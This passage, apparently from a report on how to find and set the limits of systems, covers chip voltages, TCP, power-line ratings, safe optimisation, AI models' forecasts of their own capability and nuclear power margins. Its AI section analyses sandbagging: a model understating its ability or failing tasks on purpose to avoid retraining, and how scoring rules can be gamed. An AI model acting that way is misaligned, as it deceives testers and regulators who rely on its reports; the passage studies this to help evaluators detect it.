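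Razor also has a second limit at a lower voltage, where even the later copy would be wrong and the chip could no longer detect its mistakes. Before the chip runs, its designers have to work out this limit and ensure that the voltage will stay above it under worst-case conditions. Razor can find the first limit by trial and error only because the designers have already done this.

### Sending data faster until some of it gets lost

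When computers send too much data through one link, the router in front of it runs out of memory and drops packets, the small blocks in which data travel. A sender usually has no information about the link's capacity or how many others are using it, so TCP, the protocol that has carried most internet traffic, finds a usable rate by trial and error. In the classic version, the sender adds about one packet per round trip to the amount it has in transit. When a packet goes missing, the sender halves that amount and then starts increasing it again.

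Suppose there is room for 100 packets. The sender climbs from 50 to 100, loses one and drops back to 50. The climb takes about 50 round trips, with an average of 75 packets in each. The sender therefore loses one packet in about 3,750 and sends it again. It fills only three quarters of the available room on average, though a queue of packets at the router can keep the link busier than that.

In October 1986, the internet data rate between two sites in Berkeley, only 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40, partly because senders reacted to missing packets by sending more copies. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Van Jacobson and Michael Karels described a remedy in which senders find the network's limit while they run. In their test of several connections sharing one link, more than a third of the packets were repeats without congestion control, compared with about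 1% with it.

A lost packet is easy to detect, but it is not a very reliable sign that a link is full. On a wireless connection, interference can destroy packets while the link is half empty, and the sender then slows down unnecessarily. Some newer versions of the method also measure how long packets take, because delays grow as the queue builds up, before the router drops anything.

An investigator should also not assume that the limit a sender finds is the link's capacity. If four senders share a link with room for 100 packets, each will settle at around 25, which is only its share. A sender with ten packets to deliver won't reach even that share.

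### Updating the limits of power lines

A power line gets hotter as it carries more current. If it gets too hot, it sags towards whatever is underneath, and the metal may weaken permanently. Grid companies have traditionally given each line a fixed limit, or static rating, that assumes hot weather and little wind. Many use one rating for summer and another for winter. The weather is usually cooler or windier than the rating assumes, so most of the time the line could carry more.

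How much more depends on a balance between heating and cooling. At the line's maximum temperature,

I²R + heat from the sun = heat lost to the air + heat radiated away

where I is the current and R is the line's resistance. Suppose a metre of line can lose 80 watts and the sun adds 10, which leaves 70 for the current. If a breeze raises the loss to 150 watts, 140 are left for the current, twice as much. Since heating grows with the square of the current, the line can carry √2 times as much current, a gain of 41%.

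Grid companies can use this in two ways. An ambient-adjusted rating recalculates the limit at least every hour from the forecast air temperature and whether the sun is up. Dynamic line rating also accounts for wind and other local weather, and some versions use sensors to measure the line's own temperature, tension or sag. *Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings* (Tsuchida, 2026) puts the usual gain over static ratings at 5% to 15% for the first method and 10% to 40% or more for the second.

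Unlike Razor, dynamic line rating doesn't have to push anything to its limit. The physics is well enough understood that engineers can calculate the limit from a lightly loaded line, provided they have decided how hot the line may get. Great River Energy, a power cooperative in Minnesota, checked its engineering model against the sensor readings and found the model very accurate. It compared both methods with its old seasonal ratings on one line from July 2024 to July 2025:

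| Average change from the seasonal rating | Ambient-adjusted | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | +20.1% | +50.5% |
| Winter | −8.8% | +22.5% |

That winter was warmer than the seasonal rating assumed, so correcting for temperature alone lowered the limit. The dynamic rating also included the wind, which more than offset the warmth. In summer, the seasonal rating was too low most of the time, but about 2% to 3% of the time it was above the dynamic rating and therefore too high. Without measurements, the operators couldn't have known when that was. Correcting only for temperature can also be risky. Tsuchida cites a warning from the Electric Power Research Institute that on a cool day with little wind, an ambient-adjusted rating could let a line run more than 30°C hotter than assumed.

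The largest financial gain comes from Pennsylvania, where the utility PPL installed sensors on two congested routes. Congestion means cheap electricity can't get through, so customers must buy more expensive electricity from elsewhere. PPL saved about $2 million on one route and nearly $60 million on the other, with equipment that cost less than $1 million. The equipment clearly paid for itself quickly, but the exact rate is uncertain because Tsuchida describes the larger saving once as annual and once as covering a single winter.

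These results probably overstate the method's typical gains. Tsuchida wrote the paper for a renewable energy industry group, with help from companies that sell the sensors. Utilities also install the sensors first where they expect the largest gains, and Great River Energy chose its most congested lines. Tsuchida expects the best results on windy routes and on lines that are still congested after the simpler correction, so nobody should assume a 50% gain across a whole grid.

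The wire may not be the weakest part of a route either. Great River Energy put sensors on one line where some spans, including one over a railway, would sag too low before the metal got too hot. Elsewhere, a transformer or voltage stability may set the limit, and more wind doesn't raise it. Entergy, a utility in the southern United States, is installing more than 600 sensors along 1,125 miles of line. T&D World's *Entergy Deploys Advanced Transmission Technology Across 1,125 Miles of Existing Lines* reports that the project also upgrades substations, because their equipment could otherwise limit the extra power.

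US rules require only the simpler method. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)'s *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), known as Order 881, replaces static ratings with ambient-adjusted ones, except on lines whose limit doesn't depend on air temperature or sunshine. PJM announced in March 2026 that it was the first regional grid operator to use the new ratings. ISO New England plans to follow in late 2026, after a 17-month delay covered in RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Implementation Delay for ISO-NE Order 881 Compliance* (2025). MISO, which runs much of the grid in the central United States, has until 2028. It received almost three extra years, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Gives MISO 3 More Years on Ambient-Adjusted Ratings* (2026).

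FERC's *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024) outlines a rule that would go further, requiring ratings to reflect the sun's position and forecast cloud and wind. Tsuchida reports that the commission hadn't made a final decision by July 2026. However, grid planners already have to consider dynamic ratings when they plan new lines for the long term.

### Trying only settings that should be safe

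With some machines, going past a limit even once can cause serious harm. A drone with badly tuned controls may crash, and a medical stimulator with the wrong settings may hurt the patient. SafeOpt, introduced by Yanan Sui and colleagues in 2015, is a method for improving such systems without knowingly trying an unsafe setting.

SafeOpt begins with at least one setting already known to be safe. After each trial, a statistical model gives a range of plausible results for every setting. SafeOpt then works out which untried settings must be safe if the result can't change faster than an assumed maximum slope. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best and those that might reveal further safe settings, and it tries the one with the widest range of plausible results.

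Here is one step for a machine whose stress must not exceed 100. At the present load, the stress is at most 74, including any measurement error, and the engineers assume that it rises by at most 2 for each unit of load. A load increase of d is safe if

74 + 2d ≤ 100

so d can be at most 13. If the stress actually rises by only 1 per unit, it will be 87 after a step of 13. The remaining room is then 13, and the next step can be 6.5 units, then 3.25, and so on. Ignoring measurement error, the machine gets closer and closer to the true limit, 26 units above where it started. Three trials cover seven eighths of the distance.

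If the assumed slope is too low, even the first step can do damage. Suppose the stress actually rises by 3 per unit. Then the step of 13 could take it to 74 + 39 = 113, well over the ceiling, although the calculated value was 100. The safe step would have been 26/3, or about 8.7 units. Assuming too high a slope is much less dangerous, but slower. With an assumed slope of 6 and a true slope of 1, the machine would need twelve trials to cover the distance that three covered before.

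The machine can't safely discover the maximum slope by probing. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that every trial used to estimate the slope would already have to be safe. Even a hundred gentle trials wouldn't rule out a steeper rise just beyond them, which is the same problem as with the 300 runs at 80. The figure has to come from another source, such as the physics of the machine or tests on an expendable copy.

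A correct assumption about the slope doesn't prevent unsafe trials if the model's range of plausible results is too narrow. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function, with an assumed slope 10% above the true maximum. It tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs, though this rate may not hold for other functions. They had used a common shortcut that sets the range at two standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which was too narrow. When they tested the shortcut on 100 functions, with 10,000 sets of data for each, the true function left the range in 27% of cases on average, with large differences between functions.

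As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt used a shortcut of this kind, which cancels the mathematical guarantee of safety. They propose wider ranges that restore the guarantee. They also propose a variant, LoSBO, that is safe without one of the original assumptions that was especially hard to check. In simulation, it performed better than existing methods on several kinds of function. LoSBO still needs the maximum slope, so assuming too low a slope would still be dangerous.

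Engineers have nevertheless used such methods successfully on real equipment, including robots. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tuned the controls of small four-rotor aircraft with a version that uses only the model's ranges, without the slope. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several safety limits at once, which matters for a machine that can fail in more than one way.

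The gain depends on how far the safe settings extend from the starting point, so no single percentage describes it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the goal as the best setting within the largest safe region that can be reached from the start. That setting can be far from the best overall. The shaft of a large turbine, for example, may vibrate badly at one speed and run smoothly above it. A method that only moves to neighbouring safe settings would stop below that speed and treat it as the limit.

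*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for widening the safe region in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. This is wasteful when the goal is to find the best setting, but it's closer to what an investigator needs to find the system's limits.

### Robots that build a model of their own body

A robot can also work out what it might do by learning how its own body is built. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, 2006) demonstrated this with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and tilt sensors. The robot started without knowing how its parts were connected.

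The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software generated several models of the body that would have tilted in about the same way, and looked for the movement on which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the software discarded the models that had predicted the result badly. After several rounds, the software used the best remaining model to design a way of walking in simulation, and the robot tried it on the floor. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different way to move.

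Choosing movements on which the candidates disagreed gave more accurate models than choosing movements at random. The same idea could help a machine find its limit, because a trial is most informative where the competing explanations predict different results. For the machine capped at 80, that is somewhat above 80, where the three rows of the table begin to differ.

But a self-model contains only what the robot's movements can reveal. Gentle movements show how long a leg is and how its joints connect, but not the load that would break the leg. The robot can use its model to predict how it would tilt during a jump it has never made, but not whether it would withstand the landing.

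### What a capped system can still work out

A load record that flattens at exactly 80 suggests that something other than the system's true limit is capping the load, but it doesn't show how much more the system could handle. The same was true of the ward that never held more than 20 patients.

A system's sensors may give a rough idea of its limits. Suppose a bearing reaches 60°C at a load of 60, 66°C at 70 and 74°C at 80, and it must stay below 90°C. A straight line fits these readings to within a degree and predicts about 88°C at a load of 100. A curve in which each increase is 2 degrees larger than the last fits them exactly and predicts 96°C. Whether 100 seems safe therefore depends on a difference of less than one degree in the readings so far. Better thermometers would help, as would a trial at 85 if it were allowed, but another part might still fail before the bearing does.

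Sometimes a system exceeds its cap by accident. If a neighbouring machine stops, this one may carry 95 for two minutes before its controls bring it back to 80. That proves it can carry 95 for two minutes, which 300 runs at 80 could not. But one success is very weak evidence of reliability. By the calculation used for the 300 runs, it shows only that the failure rate is probably below 95%. Heat damage may also take an hour to appear. An investigator should look for such events in the raw sensor log rather than in hourly averages, because an hour with two minutes at 95 and the rest at 80 averages only 80.5.

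Other machines of the same design may have run at higher loads elsewhere. They are probably the best evidence available to a capped system, but individual units differ. The 33 Razor chips had the same design, yet at 120 megahertz their first errors appeared anywhere from 1.76 volts down to 1.46. A new chip from the same production would have about a 1 in 34 chance of showing its first errors at a higher voltage than any of them. For machines that age, the comparison also has to allow for wear, because a ten-year-old turbine may have a lower limit than a new one.

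Filtering is harder to overcome than a cap, because the system may have been near its limit without keeping any record of it. Suppose the runs are numbered from 1 to 400, but the operator has deleted 100 of them, and the remaining 300 all succeeded. The system's true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to a quarter. Gaps in the numbering show that runs were deleted, but not how many of those runs failed. If the operator also renumbers the remaining runs, there are no gaps, and only a record outside the operator's control, such as a fuel meter or a repair invoice, could reveal the deletion.

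An AI model may be able to predict its success on a task it has never attempted, but somebody has to check those predictions against real attempts. A machine's predictions about higher loads also need checking, because a model fitted to loads below 80 can be accurate at every load tested and still be wrong at 90.

None of these methods can find the limit of a part that fails without warning. If a ceramic component cracks at 90 and nothing measurable changes before then, better sensors or more runs at 80 won't reveal that limit. The sister units won't help either if they all have the same cap. The people responsible would have to load a spare component until it breaks.

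## What AI systems can say about their own capability

Anyone can ask an AI model whether it could solve a problem it has never tried. If its answers were reliable, a regulator could ask the model instead of relying on the developer's estimate, which may be too low.

A model's knowledge of its own capability can involve three different abilities. The model might be able to tell whether an answer it has just given is right, predict before starting a task whether it will succeed, or discover abilities that nobody has asked about. Having one of these abilities doesn't necessarily mean having the others. For example, a student can be good at finding mistakes in finished homework but bad at predicting next week's exam mark, and neither skill would help them discover a talent for chess.

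### Scoring a prediction

A model's predictions are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds, so that it solves about 70% of the tasks on which it gives itself a 70% chance. A model that solves 70% of all tasks and answers "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't separate the easy tasks from the impossible ones, so researchers also measure how well the predictions rank the tasks. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model solved had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

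The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, rewards both qualities:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of task 70% of the time. If it states the probability p, its expected score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

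The best it can do is 0.21, by answering 70%. Answering 90% gives 0.25, and answering 40% gives 0.30.

Like the Soviet bonus with three rates, the score rewards an honest estimate only if nothing else depends on that estimate. Suppose a low estimate also helps the model avoid retraining, and each 10-point reduction in the estimate is worth as much to it as a 0.08 improvement in its score. If its honest estimate is 70%, it then does best by answering 30%, which worsens its score by 0.16 but brings an advantage worth 0.32.

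A model that can fail on purpose has an even better option. If it answers 0% and then fails every time, it gets a perfect Brier score of 0, so a good Brier score alone can't rule out sandbagging. The 70% result also assumes that the model tries its best. Testers could encourage this by rewarding success as well. In this example, a reward of more than 0.3 per success would make trying and answering 70% the better choice.

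### Judging a finished answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed Anthropic's models their own answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions and measured the probability the models assigned to each answer being true. When the prompt included worked examples, these estimates were reasonably well calibrated, and larger models generally did better. Without examples, the estimates mostly stayed near 50%.

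Most of these models hadn't yet been trained as assistants. In a quick check on models that had been, calibration looked very poor, but one simple adjustment to their probabilities largely fixed it.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives Brier scores for newer models' confidence in their answers. More accurate models tend to get better scores anyway, so for comparison, the last column of this table shows the score each model would have got by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time.

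| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Sonnet 4's estimates were slightly worse than a constant guess. Opus 4.6's were much better than a constant guess and about as good as the human's, though a comparison with one person is weak evidence.

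Models find it harder to judge long pieces of work. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated how well their programs would do on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s for several programs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5, under the same procedure as Sol, usually underestimated its scores by more than 10 points.

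### Predicting success before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off the models' private reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before predicting whether they could. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them, but more capable models tended to predict better only in the Claude family.

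In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they gained experience, mainly because they declined more contracts. They became only slightly better at choosing which to decline. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. The models' decisions mostly matched their stated estimates of success, which suggests that the estimates reflected the expectations behind those decisions.

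Later models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest openly released models, and two small models on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chance of success by 13 to 15 points, and the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

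The error can be much larger on problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine, or about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than answering 50% every time. Answering 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved two of the 42 problems it rated at 50% to 59%, and three of the eight it rated at 80% to 89%. An investigator could use such estimates to decide what to test first, but shouldn't read them as probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that act through tools.

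One might expect a model to predict better once it has started work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 software tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After reviewing the finished work |
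|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work, but by nearly the same amount whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. They rose when the second copy was given a finished, plausible-looking program. Asking it to look for bugs reduced this overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the request lowered the estimates for good and bad programs about equally, so it didn't help tell them apart.

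Barkan and colleagues saw a different pattern on another set of software tasks, where the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), confidence halfway through long tasks averaged 77%, while the actual success rate was 31%.

Models therefore err mostly towards overconfidence, with exceptions such as the marks Opus 5 gave its own programs. Newer models don't reliably err less. The Claude results are encouraging, but the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds that better reasoning doesn't automatically improve self-monitoring.

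### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard

A model can predict fairly well whether it will answer a question correctly without knowing anything about itself, because some questions are hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues faced this problem when they trained models to make such predictions. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct answers as the target. On new trivia questions, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. On a story-completion task, it was only 0.61, but training on that task as well raised it to 0.85. When they compared two similarly capable models with different training data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

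Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether 20 models knew which questions they could answer on six benchmarks. If models have this self-knowledge, then when one says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first should do better on that question. Moran and Whiting found almost no such effect after allowing for differences in the models' overall success. A Claude model's self-assessments matched a Gemini model's performance about as well as they matched the Claude model's own. An apparent effect in mathematics arose only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. The models could answer only yes or no, so the study may have missed finer distinctions.

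If this is right, an investigator could get nearly the same forecast from another company's model, which should be less likely to distort it. But that forecast would describe what is hard for models in general, so it would miss an unusual ability, which is what the investigator most needs to find.

### Finding abilities nobody asked about

A forecast requires somebody to name the task. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use a "scientist" model to propose tasks and a "subject" model, which can be a copy of the scientist, to attempt them.

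In each round, the scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as code, with instructions and a scoring method. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty. If the family is too similar to existing ones, the scientist discards it. Otherwise, the subject attempts the tasks several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds, or a failure if the subject consistently fails. Software then groups related tasks into a map, and the scientist writes a report on the strengths and weaknesses in each group.

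With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. They also largely agreed with the automatic scoring (F1 = 0.86). F1 is high only if people accept most of the answers that the scorer passes, and the scorer passes most of the answers that people accept. The scorer was slightly too generous. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. It's unclear whether the scorer or the participants were less accurate on those tasks, since the participants may not have been able to check the answers either. *ProbeLLM* (2026) criticises automated tests more generally for often relying on model-written cases that nobody validated.

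The map depends heavily on which tasks the scientist proposes. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it found 2,873 distinct tasks in 46 groups. Even after 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as scientist, about a fifth of the new proposals were different enough to keep. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, and say the method should add to existing safety tests rather than replace them.

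All the tasks were single exchanges of text, so the map doesn't cover work that takes hours or requires tools. As in other tests, a recorded failure is weaker evidence than a recorded success, which an investigator can check by running the task again. It would be sensible to use another company's model as the scientist, because a model hiding an ability could avoid proposing tasks that need it.

### Could a model correct its operator's low figure?

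Suppose a developer declares that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and a regulator who prompts the model for its own estimate gets 60%. The gap could come from the model overestimating its ability rather than the developer understating it. Gemini 3 Pro overestimated its success by 55 points after reviewing its work, with no sign that anyone was hiding anything. An estimate of 20% would hardly be independent evidence for the developer's figure, because the developer chose the model's training.

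Training can change what a model reports about itself. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named a type of coal when asked directly, but claimed ignorance when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" After further training, it gave the right answer both times. A developer could presumably also train a model to deny knowledge it has. Even when a developer acts in good faith, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that teaching a model to assess itself may alter the ability it is assessing.

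A model also can't account for tools it doesn't know about. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games by switching on two harness settings. Before that, an honest forecast based on Sol's experience in the old harness would have been far too low. A model also can't have read the results of its final tests during training, because nobody runs them until training is over.

A sandbagging model has its own reason to understate its ability. Barkan and colleagues point out that it needs accurate self-knowledge to hit a particular score below its true ability. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions but believes it can solve 80, including those 60. To score 40, it picks 40 of the 80 at random, tries those and deliberately fails the rest. It gets about 30 right, because only three quarters of its picks are questions it can solve. Barkan and colleagues think this undershooting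 would probably be detectable in the models they tested. But a model that only needs to stay below a threshold can still succeed if it undershoots, and a tester who doesn't know the target score can't tell that the model missed it.

A model's answers may be more useful if the regulator asks what the model would need to succeed. If the answer is a debugger and ten times as many tokens, the tester can provide both and run the task again. If the model then succeeds, the declared figure was too low for those conditions, even if the model's self-knowledge is poor.

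### Which self-reports results can check

If a model claims it can do a task, and someone can recognise a correct result, a single success confirms the ability. Checking a claimed success rate takes many tasks. If a model predicts 80% on each of 100 independent tasks, it should solve about 80, and chance will usually move the total by only about four in either direction. If it solves 60, the prediction was almost certainly too high for the test conditions, or the model wasn't trying. Accurate forecasts about programming wouldn't justify trusting the model's forecasts about chemistry, since *MIRROR* (2026) found that calibration hardly carries over from one subject to another.

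A model's claim that it can't do something needs the same checks as a developer's claim about the model. If serious attempts to get the model to do the task fail, the claim becomes more plausible, but the evidence is the failed attempts, not the model's statement.

Some of a model's claims about its capability can't be checked against results. Testers can't let a model release a pathogen to see whether its plan works, and if a decision is due this month, they can't wait ten years to see whether a forecast about a research project was right. They can test parts of such tasks, but they need a separate argument that success or failure on the parts carries over to the whole task. A score alone also can't verify a model's statement that it tried its best. A regulator shouldn't accept either kind of statement as evidence that a model is safe, even if the model has predicted its programming results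 well.

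## Setting the working limit once the true one is known

Suppose tests show that a turbine trips at 130 megawatts. Somebody still has to decide how hard the crew may run it from day to day. The margin below 130 has to cover anything that could make the load higher than the meter shows or the turbine weaker than it was in the test.

### What a safety allowance has to cover

The plant with a working limit of 110 megawatts has a margin of 20. Suppose its engineers took the figure of 130 from a test on another turbine of the same design. They might have arrived at the 20 like this:

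| What could go wrong | Allowance | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The meter reads low | 3 MW | A better meter |
| This turbine is weaker than the one in the test | 4 MW | Testing this turbine |
| Parts wear before the next inspection | 4 MW | More frequent inspections |
| A heatwave or a disturbance on the grid | 5 MW | Forecasts, in part |
| The crew overshoot the limit | 6 MW | Training and automatic controls |

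These figures add up to 22, but the meter's error has nothing to do with the difference between the two turbines, so both are unlikely to be at their worst together. For independent errors like these, engineers often take the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(3² + 4²) = 5 megawatts

The other three allowances add 15, which makes 20.

A better meter, with an error of 1 megawatt, would reduce the combined allowance from 5 megawatts to about 4.1. The working limit could then rise by only 0.9 megawatts, although the meter's error would have fallen by 2. Testing this turbine instead would raise the limit by 2 megawatts, and doing both would raise it by 4. It is therefore worth finding the largest uncertainty before buying a better meter. The square-root rule fails if the errors tend to occur together. If the meter reads low in hot weather, when the turbine is weakest, the engineers should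 add the two allowances in full.

Measurement can shrink some of the other allowances, as when a grid company measures the wind instead of assuming there is none. But it can't show what mistakes the crew will make, and a higher load may cause a failure nobody anticipated. For example, a perfect reading of the steam flow wouldn't have predicted the failure at Quad Cities, a nuclear station in Illinois, after it raised its power in 2002. The extra steam caused an unexpected acoustic resonance that damaged the steam dryer, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010).

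### The 2% allowance at American nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant's licence limits how much heat its reactor may produce. The owner must also show that the emergency cooling would cope with an accident such as a burst pipe. Owners traditionally had to assume in that analysis that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, in case the instruments read low (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission [NRC], 2007).

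Most of the uncertainty comes from one measurement. Operators calculate the reactor's heat from the flow of feedwater, the water that the reactor turns into steam, so a flow reading that is 1% too low makes the power look about 1% too low. In 2000 the NRC began to let owners assume less than 102% if they could show that their instruments were more accurate. The power used in the accident analysis stays the same, and the licensed power moves up towards it:

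1.02 × old limit = (1 + u) × new limit

Here u is the remaining measurement error. With an error of 0.5%, the new limit is 1.02/1.005 times the old one, an increase of about 1.5%. With an error of 0.3%, the increase is about 1.7%. Sensia's *Measurement Solutions*, a brochure from a maker of ultrasonic flow meters, claims an accuracy better than 0.3% in most cases.

This is about the safest way to use up a margin, because the 2% had a single stated purpose and the owner has to prove that a smaller margin is enough for it. The increase also ends automatically if the meter is out of service for longer than a set limit, typically 48 or 72 hours (Rebstock, 2003, *Bases for Concern Regarding Byron Thermal Power Operating Point*). But a meter can give wrong readings while it appears to be working.

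### How Byron and Braidwood exceeded their limits

Exelon ran two nuclear stations in Illinois, Byron and Braidwood, each with two reactors of nominally the same design. They measured feedwater flow with venturis, narrow sections of pipe where the pressure drops as the water speeds up. Deposits can make a venturi read too high, so the crew unknowingly run the reactor below its limit. Exelon installed ultrasonic meters in 1999 to correct for this. According to Exelon's *Byron Station Thermal Power Measurement* (2003), the company did not intend to exceed the licensed power.

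The meters measure how long swirls in the water take to travel between two points on a pipe. At Byron, pressure pulses in the pipes created noise that made the measured time too long, so the calculated flow and reactor power were too low. The crew raised the power until the reading was back at 100%.

Engineers had doubts before Byron began using the meters. *An AMAG Analogy* (2004), a case study for training Exelon's staff, recounts that tests in 1999 indicated an unexpected difference between two plants, with Byron gaining 12 megawatts more per reactor than Braidwood. An outside engineering firm said that raising the power "seems imprudent" without better data. In January 2000, four technical staff at Byron voted against using the meters, but the plan went ahead on the grounds that nobody had found anything wrong with the technology. The reports to senior managers left out these objections,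 and Byron started using the meters in May.

A month later, an engineer at Braidwood wrote that many other readings put Byron's reactors about 1.36% above Braidwood's. Either the ultrasonic meters were wrong, or all the other instruments were wrong in the same direction and by about the same amount. The engineer asked for a review by somebody with "no vested interest in the outcome", but nobody took charge of it.

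In February 2002, two engineers from another part of Exelon concluded that Byron was probably running at too high a power. Byron's vice president had the corrections removed, which cut each reactor's output by about 23 megawatts. Five days later, the fuel department reported that its data could neither confirm nor refute the meters' results, and Byron put the corrections back. This was poor practice, because when the evidence about a safety limit is inconclusive, the plant should stay at the lower power until somebody resolves the question.

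By January 2003 the NRC was asking questions too. Rebstock, an NRC engineer, pointed out that Byron was producing more electricity at a reported 97.9% of its permitted power than Braidwood was at 100%. Each unusual reading at Byron might be within its normal range, but all of them suggested higher power, whereas random errors would have gone both ways. If six independent readings are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all six are too high is 1 in 64. Rebstock also noticed that Exelon didn't seem to have considered whether Braidwood's meters might be the faulty ones.

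Exelon assured the NRC that Byron was within its limit, but it also began a new series of tests. It installed another ultrasonic meter on the main feedwater pipe and compared its reading with the total from the four smaller pipes that branch off it. The two figures agreed at one of Braidwood's reactors, but at Byron 1, in August 2003, they differed by 1.572%, more than twice the permitted 0.70%, and Exelon reduced the reactor's power.

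The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003* (2003) gave initial estimates that Byron's two reactors had potentially exceeded their limits by about 1.5% and 0.6%, and Braidwood 2 by up to 0.8%. Exelon's early figures for Byron assumed that the new meter on the main pipe was right. A test with a radioactive tracer then showed that this meter also read low and that the old venturis had been accurate. Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded* (2004) therefore raised the worst-case figures to 2.62% and 1.88%, and conceded that noise didn't fully explain the error. Checking the meters against another of the same kind had hidden part of the error.

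The 2.62% excess was larger than the traditional 2% allowance, but the reactors had other margins. When Exelon repeated its safety analyses at 102.62% plus another 2% for measurement error, the results still met every criterion. King (2006), in *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info*, quotes the NRC's finding that the matter had very low safety significance, though Exelon had "missed several opportunities" to discover it. Plants that gave up part of the 2% allowance because they had such a meter were relying on those same margins.

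The NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) counted 30 American reactors with this type of meter. Seventeen used it to recover lost power, as Byron did, which the NRC hadn't specifically reviewed. The other 13 used it to justify a higher licensed limit. Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, gave up an approved 1.6% increase before putting it into effect, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. By June 2007, the meter had led to excess power at six plants, according to the NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007). The NRC suspended its approval of the meter that September, partly because the manufacturer had assumed that a laboratory calibration would hold in a working plant.

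Better measurement can still sometimes justify higher power. The NRC re-examined a competing meter and found a sound basis for using it. In 2011 Exelon asked to raise power by about 1.63% at all four Byron and Braidwood reactors with equipment from that meter's manufacturer, and the NRC approved the increases in February 2014, NS Energy reported.

### How cost and workload use up a margin

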